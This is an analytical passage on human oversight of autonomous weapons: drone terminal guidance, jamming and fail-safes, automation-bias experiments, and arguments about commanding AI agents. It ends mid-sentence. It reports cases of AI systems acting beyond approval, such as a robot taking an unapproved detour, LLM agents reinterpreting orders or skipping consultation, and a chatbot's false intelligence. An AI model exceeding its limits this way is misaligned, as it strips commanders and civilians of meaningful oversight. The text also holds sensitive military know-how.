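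The Hornet drone cruises at 99 kilometers an hour, according to StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026). At that speed, it covers 500 meters in about 18 seconds. In that time, somebody could leave a house and walk 25 meters to the vehicle under attack.

The pilot may have much less time than that to react. If a jammer cuts the link 250 meters from the target, the pilot can intervene only in the first 9 seconds. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. If somebody appears 5 seconds before the link fails, a 2.5-second lag leaves the pilot only 2.5 seconds to see the person, understand the danger and send a command, which is less than the average driver takes to touch the brake.

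Better software can lengthen the period in which nobody is in control. CSIS found that drones in combat could typically recognize targets from about a kilometer away, and from up to two in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone that locks on from those distances flies for 36 or 72 seconds before reaching its target. Better software can also weaken the pilot's original choice of target. In October 2026, a Ukrainian pilot told Radio Svoboda that the AI could mark a target a kilometer away that the pilot might not see. A pilot who accepts that mark without a clear view is relying on the software to choose the target.

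### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Jakub Jajcay, who served on a drone team in Ukraine, published his own count of the team's results in War on the Rocks. CSIS based its figures on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and drone makers.

| Type of flight | Share that hit the target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions by small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | CSIS |
| FPV missions by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | CSIS |
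| Sorties by Jajcay's team | 43% | War on the Rocks |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | About 10–20% | CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | About 70–80% | CSIS |

Jajcay's share fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions his team had to decline because of weather, technical problems or jamming, so different ways of counting may explain part of the gap between sources. The companies CSIS interviewed also had an interest in high figures for their products, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of similar pilots attacking similar targets.

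The improvement is probably still large. At a hit rate of 15 percent, a unit needs nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs 1.3. This fits CSIS's report that units with the new guidance often use one or two drones where they used eight or nine before. The guidance may help beginners most. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports an estimate that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective.

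These rates measure whether a drone reached the target the pilot chose, so a drone that hits the wrong house counts as a hit if the pilot locked on to that house. A higher hit rate therefore makes the pilot's choice more important. If pilots choose the wrong target 100 times, about 15 of those mistakes end in a strike at the lower rate, compared with 75 at the higher one.

CSIS reports that drone operators can learn the automated modes in 30 minutes to a day. This makes pilots easier to replace, but someone with one day's training may be unable to finish an attack by hand if fog or smoke stops the software from working. This is a worse problem than fading skills, because the person never learned to fly manually. Drone schools often teach both manual and automated flying, which reduces the risk.

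### Fiber-optic links

Some drones avoid jamming by unrolling a thin fiber-optic cable behind them. The cable carries video and commands, so the pilot can see the target and break off the attack almost until impact. The pilot's reaction time limits how late this can happen. If the pilot takes 2.72 seconds to respond, like the average driver, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour will travel another 76 meters in that time.

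Fiber-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Their range is also growing. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company sells reels of optical fiber up to 100 kilometers long on the Russian market. But the cable's weight limits how much explosive and battery a drone can carry, and the cable can snag or break.

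The fiber has also become expensive. The Russian state outlet Vesti cites a Financial Times report from November 2026 that the price had risen from about $4 to $30 a kilometer since the spring. At those prices, the cost of fiber for a 20-kilometer flight rose from $80 to $600. The newspaper expected demand from drone makers to reach 146 million kilometers by the end of the year, 155 percent more than a year earlier.

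Fiber and terminal guidance both defeat jamming, but only fiber keeps a person in control. If fiber becomes too expensive, units are likely to rely more on terminal guidance, and pilots will be able to call off fewer attacks.

### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with small drones hidden in trucks. The SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* describes how agents brought 150 drones to the airfields inside small houses. Pilots steered the drones remotely.

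Accounts differ on how much the software did. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that open-source autopilot software kept the drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost the signal. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets, and quotes the SBU as saying that some drones that lost the signal continued their missions using AI. Butterworth-Hayes, in *Operation Spiderweb*, calls the operation fairly low-tech and says it did not involve autonomous flight control.

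In all three accounts, people chose the targets. The planners knew which bases they were attacking and what kinds of aircraft were there, and Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens. A drone that then lost contact was completing an attack a person had chosen, which fits the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The choice was also unlikely to become outdated during the flight, because a bomber parked at a military base remains a military target. The risk is greater with a car on a village road, which may pick up a passenger or drive into a crowded area while the drone is out of contact.

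### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone appears to choose its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency described this as the drone's key feature in a June 2025 statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). If the agency is right, the people who launch the drone decide where it will search but may not know what it will attack.

Nearly all the public evidence about the V2U comes from Ukraine, which has captured some of the drones but also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) calls the drone a significant step for Russia "if these reports are true." Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the drone's computer could run such software, but that the result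 would depend on how well the developers had trained the software.

Early versions of Russia's V2U strike drone had a manual mode that worked through a Ukrainian SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other link. This is the strongest evidence that the later drones flew without human control, because nobody could have steered them or called them off. It doesn't show how they picked their targets, since a drone with no link could also fly to coordinates entered before launch. The onboard computer and image-recognition software make autonomous target selection more likely.

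The best-known incident is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it seems. According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Captured V2Us still carried modems then, so an operator may have sent them there. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists an attack that injured people at a market, but it relies on press reports and adds no independent evidence about who or what chose the target.

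Ukraine may also have let a weapon choose its target without a person's approval. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet drone can select its own target even without a connection, whereas StrategyPage reports that an operator confirms targets. Both may be right if units use the drone differently. According to Reuters, Ukraine's stated position is that a person must make the decision to strike.

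In at least one Ukrainian test, nobody could take over if a drone failed. In SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, a man named Kokhanovskyy describes drones that flew for about 10 minutes and then attacked whatever they found in a set area. They sent back no video, and nobody could contact them. People flew other drones over the area afterward to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy said the method had never gone into wider use.

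### Abort functions and fail-safes

An abort function lets an operator call off an attack after launch. AeroVironment, an American company, advertises one on its Switchblade drones, which can break off an attack and try again. The function works only while the drone can receive the command. When a jammer near the target cuts the link, the operator can no longer abort, just when the camera would have given the clearest view.

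Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact. Each option has a cost:

- A drone can return or circle until the link comes back. American Reapers fly a preset route for this reason. A small battery-powered drone can't circle for long, and an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack.
- A drone can hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming, as one widely used Ukrainian system does. The pilot may regain control on the other side, but must then work out where the drone is and what has changed.
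- A drone can complete the attack on the target it has locked on to. This works best against jamming, but nobody can stop it.
- A drone can crash in open ground. This protects bystanders at the target but wastes the drone.

Suppose pilots lock drones on to 100 targets and would abort three of the attacks after seeing more, but jamming cuts the link in 60 percent of cases, whether or not the target is a good one. If the drones continue without the link, about two attacks that the pilots would have stopped go ahead. If the drones abort instead, those two attacks stop, but so do 58 that the pilots wanted. A unit fighting to survive will probably choose to have the drones continue. The tradeoff would be very different in a town where each mistake might kill a family.

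A commander could set what drones do by default when jammed according to the place, letting them continue over an empty field but making them stop near homes. Fiber-optic drones would be a better choice in a town, because the pilot could keep watching. Under the US directive, a jammed weapon has to stop when it reaches its time or area limits, because it can't receive input from its operator.

### Repair, rearming and recovery

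People also do a great deal of physical work to keep machines running. In 2011 the US Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that it needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter. The 168 included mechanics, pilots and the analysts who studied the video. Better software could replace some of the pilots and analysts, but mechanics would still have to maintain the aircraft.

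Each small drone needs less care, but armies use them in enormous numbers. People charge the batteries, attach the explosives and repair the drones that return. New software also creates work. According to CSIS, fitting one Ukrainian targeting kit to a new model of drone can take several weeks to a month because each model needs manual adjustments. Russia expects to need nearly a million drone specialists by 2030 for civilian and military work, most of them operators, technicians and other applied specialists.

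Ukraine's ground robots completed about 1,000 missions a day in October 2026, and somebody has to load and check a robot before each mission. When a robot gets stuck near the front, its unit has to abandon it, send another robot to tow it, or send soldiers into the danger that the robot was supposed to spare them.

Mechanics and armorers rarely know what a drone will attack, so they can't judge the strike, but they do judge whether the drone is fit to fly. A loose antenna or a dirty camera can leave a pilot unable to see a civilian or send an abort command. They can refuse to release a faulty drone before takeoff, when jamming can't interfere, although a commander in a hurry may overrule them or use another drone.

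## What experiments show about people checking machines

Approvers, supervisors and fallback operators all have to notice when a machine is wrong. Accident reports describe cases in which they didn't, but can't show how often this happens. In an experiment, researchers decide how many errors to show participants and count how many the participants catch.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a tractor that software has labeled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* gives the example of software that picks out weapons, camouflage and vehicles in a soldier's camera feed. A soldier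 who gets used to such software may overlook a rifle it hasn't marked.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice because it comes from software. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review covering several professions, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) note that people may abandon an accurate system after seeing it fail once.

In a military example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Training crews to be more suspicious of their computers would not have prevented this.

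Errors of commission are the easiest of these to study, because an experimenter only has to give people bad advice and see whether they take it. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they could change their answers. Omission is probably the greater danger for people who supervise many machines.

### How often people follow bad advice

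The highest rates come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight gray images flash by for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

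When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent of the time in the second (423 participants). Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 percent, respectively, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

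Although the robot had told participants that it could be wrong, in the second experiment they rated it better at the task than themselves (3.78 out of 5, compared with 2.85). People who believed that, and who were only about 55 percent confident in their own first answers, had good reason to change them. They were wrong to assume the robot was competent, since nobody had told them how often it was right.

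The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot on a screen, and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that answered in a text box. An officer reading recommendations in an ordinary window at a headquarters is therefore unlikely to be much harder to sway. Participants showed some caution about killing, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

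People did much better in an experiment that let them check the advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each partly hidden aircraft, and could change their answer after getting advice that the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

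In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The paper's headline figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 percent, because they give the cases of following wrong advice as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

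These rates cannot be compared directly with Holbrook's, because only people who start with the right answer can switch to a wrong one. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If each group was as accurate in the real rounds, cadets abandoned about 11 percent of their right answers after wrong advice, and civilians about 35 percent. Even the civilians changed their minds much less often than Holbrook's participants, who could not look at the symbol again.

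An officer who approves targets from the software's summary alone is in a position like that of Holbrook's participants. A recent photograph of the target would put the officer closer to the position of the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds in the comparison suggests that it includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The researchers caution that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the software.

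### Does knowing about AI help?

The civilians came from an earlier, much larger experiment with the same aircraft task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the official who oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09.

The survey scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short course on AI could make soldiers trust it more.

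The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them were sensible to take advice. The falling end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

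Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education and exposure to AI. The cadets did score higher on AI background, but when the analysis accounted for that score, practice accuracy, age and sex, being at West Point still predicted fewer errors and AI background did not. Something else may have helped the cadets, such as training in decision-making, the academy's selection of students, or taking the task more seriously. In addition, the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and most were not American.

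### Soldiers who distrust the software

Experiments with serving personnel have found less over-trust in machines than the public debate suggests. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The experiments used a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy harm to bystanders.

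That result and the Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Participants in an experiment have no commander demanding more targets and have not recently lost friends in an attack, and they may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. The experiment is better evidence of what soldiers think of AI advice when they are free to choose than of what they do when ordered to be quick.

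Extra caution about a strike that could kill many civilians is not necessarily a failure. If the software is wrong one time in ten, an officer may reasonably accept its advice about a truck in an empty field and reject the same advice about an apartment block.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in war. Participants were openly skeptical, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who took its advice gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. But people can be poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who accepted a recommendation before thinking of a reason for it would give the same kind of answer.

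Surveys by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College also find conditional trust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how the military would use it, for what outcome and with what oversight. Service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against an enemy of similar strength. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, and again found that trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

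These are sensible things to care about, but the surveys only describe a system to officers and ask whether they would trust it. They can't show whether the same officers would spot a false entry in a target file during a night shift.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The experiments differ from a targeting staff's work in ways that could push the results in either direction.

Holbrook's participants and the cadets all gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An approver usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form a separate opinion. People who have committed to an answer have some reason to defend it, so the experiments probably understate how much approvers over-trust machines.

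The machines in these experiments were also wrong about half the time, far more often than a military would tolerate. But people check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An approver who has seen 200 good proposals in a row is therefore in a worse position to catch the next bad one than a student who has been warned to expect mistakes.

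People in laboratory experiments are not under fire, and in combat, fear and fatigue may make people rely on a machine or, as on the Vincennes, ignore one. Researchers can time drivers taking control from automation in real cars, but armies rarely let outsiders measure their targeting staffs during a war. The experiments also tested people one at a time, while a strike usually involves several people.

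Holbrook's robot gave random answers, the AI in the aircraft experiments followed a script, and neither could explain its answers. A current language model can answer questions about its recommendation, which gives a good analyst a way to find its mistakes, but it can also give a fluent argument for a false answer. Ahmed and colleagues warn that fluent, confident output gives people an illusion of correctness.

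The experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many bad targets a trained staff would approve. They are better evidence that people will give up correct judgments for worthless advice when they have no way to check it, and that some groups resist wrong advice much better than others.

### How many mistakes get through

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A checker who catches 80 percent of the mistakes lets 20 through, while one who catches 20 percent lets 80 through. Both have signed off on every strike, so a record of signatures would look the same for each.

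A second checker helps a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. If each catches 80 percent of wrong targets, the first would miss 20 out of 100 and the second would catch 16 of those, leaving four. But suppose 80 of the 100 have a flaw that anyone can see in the file, such as a photograph of a bus, while the files for the other 20 look good because the underlying intelligence is wrong. A careful reader would catch the 80 and miss the 20, and a second careful reader would miss the same 20.

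| Who checks the 100 wrong targets | How many get through |
|---|---|
| One person who catches 80 percent | 20 |
| One person who catches 20 percent | 80 |
| Two people who each catch 80 percent, with independent mistakes | 4 |
| Two people who each catch 80 percent and miss the same ones | 20 |
| Two people who each catch 20 percent, with independent mistakes | 64 |

Most real pairs of checkers fall between the third and fourth rows. They use the same database, have had the same training and feel the same pressure to finish. Each may also check less carefully because the other is there.

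People and software can also make the same mistakes. Software that recognizes vehicles tends to fail on blurred or partly hidden ones, which people also find hard, so many of its wrong proposals will look right to a person. An analyst who is 90 percent accurate on ordinary images might catch far fewer than 90 percent of the software's errors, so a military needs to test people on images its software got wrong.

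Better software can lead to more wrong strikes if the person checking its proposals becomes much less careful. For example, a checker who catches 80 percent of 100 wrong proposals lets 20 through. If developers cut the number of wrong proposals to 50, but the checker, who now rarely finds one, catches only 40 percent, then 30 get through.

The share of a machine's mistakes that a checker catches is not enough to judge the checker, because someone who rejects every proposal catches them all. If a checker also rejects 10 percent of 900 sound targets, the force does not strike 90 targets it should have. Some of those may be missile launchers that later kill people on its own side.

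### Petrov and the Chinese ship

Keating compares two real cases to argue that a human in the loop offers limited protection. The cases show how much a check can depend on what the person knows about the source.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring reported one American missile launch, then four more, and gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. An attack was believable because relations were bad; a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a false alarm anyway. He relied on two things from outside the satellite system, his idea of what a real first strike would look like and the ground radars' failure to confirm the launch. He later said that he had never been completely sure, and that other officers on his team, who lacked his civilian education,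 might have reported an attack.

The false report of nuclear cargo on the Chinese ship circulated across the US military in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Two of their four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the vessel, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

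Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, when planes were already in the air. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going.

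Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the people who planned the boarding less well, because they seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Petrov could question how reliable a new satellite was, but the planners had no reason to question a chatbot until somebody traced the claim to its source.

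The comparison can't show that people were better at checking machines in 1983. Both checks succeeded in the end. Petrov's decision is famous because he was right, and the ship made the news because the military nearly acted.

### Reducing over-trust

Of the remedies, training has the most encouraging evidence from future officers, but comparing cadets with civilians can't show which part of the training worked, if any did. A better test would be to teach half of a group of soldiers about the software's typical failures, then give the whole group the same mix of good and bad proposals. The lesson would probably need to include practice with wrong answers, since Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little general knowledge can raise trust.

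Telling people how reliable a system is can affect how much they rely on it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still in testing. The label made almost no difference to the civilians. The researchers had randomized whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no better than the other one. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a label that had no bearing on the adviser's accuracy. Officers would be misled in the same way if a supplier exaggerated its test results.

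In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations to an algorithm's recommendations made people less averse to using it and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Ahmed and colleagues warn that long explanations can overwhelm people, who then accept the answer to save effort. An approver with 90 seconds might get more use from two lines giving the age of the newest photograph and the strongest evidence against the target than from a page on how the software reached its conclusion.

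Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-trust. They suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's recommendation only to people who ask for it. But in their own results, participants who had already committed to an answer still changed it in most cases where the AI's answer differed. A first opinion protects against over-trust only if people have evidence to base it on. Requiring an approver to write down reasons has the same weakness, since the easiest reasons to write are the ones on the screen.

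An independent second check, based on a different source, deals with that problem more directly, especially if the second person doesn't see the software's label or the first person's verdict. This takes longer than a second signature, so a staff might reserve it for targets near homes or for reports that could start a war. Intelligence reports should also identify any claim that came from a chatbot. If the report on the Chinese ship had done so, the first officials to read it might have asked the question that others asked when planes were already in the air.

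A military could measure how well its checkers catch errors by planting some, much as airport screeners are tested with false images. Planted errors would also keep checkers expecting mistakes when real ones are rare. A precise measurement would take many of them. A checker who catches 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, while for one who catches 160 of 200 the range narrows to roughly 74 to 85 percent. The planted errors would have to include plausible files with false intelligence as well as obvious mislabeling, and the staff would need a dependable way to remove them before anyone could fire on one.

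Most of these remedies improve a check made late, when a proposal is already waiting for approval. The Modern War Institute's *Designing lethal decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short, information is incomplete and the decision may be irreversible. None of the experiments compared late checks with earlier ones, so they don't show whether earlier checks work better. A person who decides days ahead where a weapon may search has time to consult a second source, but can't know who will be there when the weapon arrives.

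## Setting limits before launch and answering for the result

A commander who sends autonomous weapons on an attack makes the main decisions before launch: where the weapons may search, for how long, what they may attack and what should make them stop. After launch, the weapons may choose targets without a person approving each one. If they hit the wrong thing, investigators trying to find out who is responsible will usually start with the commander.

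### The case for judging early

Supporters of this arrangement argue that people still judge the use of force, but earlier and under better conditions. An officer who spends Monday planning an attack for Wednesday can order new photographs, find out who lives nearby and wait for a lawyer's answer, while the commander in the scenario from The Cove had ninety seconds. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, adds that AI could leave people more time for such higher-level choices, though it concedes that this describes "a perfect world."

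Armies have long made some of these judgments in advance. An artillery officer who fires at a map reference 20 kilometers away can't call the shell back. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the US definition. Someone who sends such a drone for an hour over a desert where only air defense radars are transmitting has already made nearly all the important decisions. The same launch would be reckless near a civilian airport with its own radar.

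Time limits matter because a commander's knowledge of a place goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a weapon's search area at random, one every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 28 percent during a ten-minute search and 98 percent during a two-hour search.

Limits also work only if the weapon keeps to them. A drone that navigates by satellite may not detect that it has left its permitted area if an enemy is jamming the signal. Commanders also set limits on the assumption that a weapon will behave as it did in tests, and a software update can change that behavior. The Cove calls for Australia to specify when an update to targeting software should lead to a new legal review.

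### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) develop the case for early judgment into a general theory. They want it to replace the idea of "meaningful human control," which they take to mean that a person watches a system directly and can intervene. Their argument has four main premises.

1. Close control defeats the purpose of autonomy. A person who must follow every action slows the machine down, and an enemy can jam the link between them.
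2. Armies already have a way to direct subordinates without controlling them. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then work out how to carry out the mission.
3. A machine can fill enough of a subordinate's role for this to work. It can't trust its commander, but it can process orders, stay within bounds and weigh risks.
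4. The commander keeps the responsibility, because people in a chain of command decided to deploy the machine.

They conclude that people should command and that machines should handle much of the execution.

The first two premises are strong, since jamming in Ukraine regularly cuts pilots off from their drones. The third has much less support. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" on whether machines could meet four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes," relying largely on a story they wrote.

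In the story, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander tells it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The robot's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves after learning of it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, which it probably is for an ambulance.

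A weapon that behaved this way would be much more worrying, because limits on weapons are supposed to prevent the initiative that makes mission command useful. Under the US directive, a weapon that reaches its limits must stop or request input. If drones allowed to search within 10 kilometers of a point extended that radius by 7 percent, they would cover about 46 extra square kilometers that nobody had checked.

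Human subordinates can also refuse an unlawful order, and can go to prison for obeying one. A robot can't be punished, so mission command loses that safeguard when the subordinates are machines.

### When the machine interprets the order

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that early human judgment stops working with AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent plans a series of steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and repeats the process until it reaches its goal.

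Davidovic focuses on agents that combine intelligence from many sources or manage a battle, and identifies four features that make them useful but also displace people's judgment:

- Initiative: the agent decides when to collect more information and when to ask a person.
- Interpretation: the agent works out what reports and orders mean. Even a written rule about when to consult a person may have to pass through the language model.
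- Pursuit of goals: the agent divides an order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.
- Memory: earlier observations affect how the agent treats new ones, so two cases that look identical to an observer can get different treatment.

Davidovic proposes that human judgment must, at a minimum, help explain why a particular outcome happened. It isn't enough that the strike would not have happened without a person. The choice and analysis of intelligence often determine which target is hit. If an agent does that work, she argues, human judgment at that stage no longer explains much.

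One objection is that people exercised judgment when they designed, tested and launched the system. Davidovic replies that an agent may revise its plan so many times that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's explains the result. Another objection is that a person still approves the target. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor approved the charge. People could also monitor the agent as it works, but she thinks they would need another AI to keep up.

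This argument is philosophical, and Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, uses such an agent. But the Pentagon clearly wants agents. In January 2026, its innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

Human analysts have always chosen which facts reach a commander, which complicates the prosecutor example. But an analyst's judgment explains that choice, and investigators can question the analyst. The argument is also weaker when the agent can't reinterpret a limit. If separate software prevents drones from leaving a valley, the commander's decision explains why they didn't hit the town beyond it, even if the agent's reasoning explains which truck they hit inside it. Davidovic herself recommends keeping some rules outside the language model's control.

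### The scattered tanks

Just Security's example of a drone swarm is a good test of both arguments. The swarm arrives 20 minutes after scouts saw a tank formation, and by then the tanks have scattered. Some of the commander's judgments still apply, but others may not.

| What the commander judged before launch | After the tanks scatter |
|---|---|
| Enemy tanks are lawful targets | Still true, unless a crew is surrendering |
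| These are the tanks the scouts saw | Uncertain for any tank that nobody has followed |
| Few civilians are nearby | True of the original field, perhaps not of the village where a tank is hiding |
| Stopping the formation is worth the expected harm | Doubtful for a single tank that is driving away |
| The search area and time limit are acceptable | Still useful, if the drones keep to them |

A tank moving at 30 kilometers an hour can travel 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometers. If the commander lets the drones search only within 2 kilometers of the tank's original position, they will cover 4 percent of that area and may miss most of the tanks. If the drones search all of it, the commander's knowledge of the original field is of little use for judging most of the places where they could attack.

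A lone tank of the right model may not belong to the formation. If the formation has ten tanks and five others of the same model are in the area, a tank picked at random has a one-in-three chance of being from outside the formation. That tank might still be a lawful target if it is the enemy's. But Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so it might also belong to the commander's own side.

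The wording of the commander's order determines who decides whether the tank belongs among the targets. If the order is "Attack tanks within 2 kilometers of this point for the next 15 minutes," the commander has decided where and when to attack, and the software has to recognize a tank. "Destroy the formation" leaves the software to decide what still counts as part of the formation. An operator with a working video link could make that choice instead, if there were time to look at each tank.

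Mission command could help here. If the swarm's orders give the purpose as keeping the tanks away from a bridge, a system that applied the purpose correctly would leave a fleeing tank alone. It might also attack tanks that the commander never selected because they were heading for the bridge. In both cases the software would be judging what the purpose requires. A language-model agent making this judgment might also decide that a blurry image was good enough and that it didn't need to ask anyone, which is the situation Davidovic describes.

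The surest way to preserve the commander's original choice of targets is to keep watching them. If a reconnaissance drone follows the tanks as they scatter, each is still one the commander chose. Somebody would still have to check the surroundings again, because a tank may have driven into a village with people in it.

### People who work under a machine's direction

A machine can also choose targets for people to attack. Military planners often call a team of people and machines a "centaur," with a human head directing a mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to work the other way around, with an AI as the head and people as the body, mainly because AI has improved faster at mental tasks than robots have at physical ones. In Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers to the items they need to collect, and people do the collecting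 because picking up objects of many shapes is still hard for machines. Soldiers might similarly load and move guns while software selects the targets.

Software could end up in command without anyone formally putting it there. Sparrow and Henschke think soldiers who see that an AI is usually right will stop contradicting it and gradually come to treat its advice as orders. Commanders may also feel obliged to use AI-led teams if those teams win battles and lose fewer soldiers.

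Sparrow and Henschke consider several objections:

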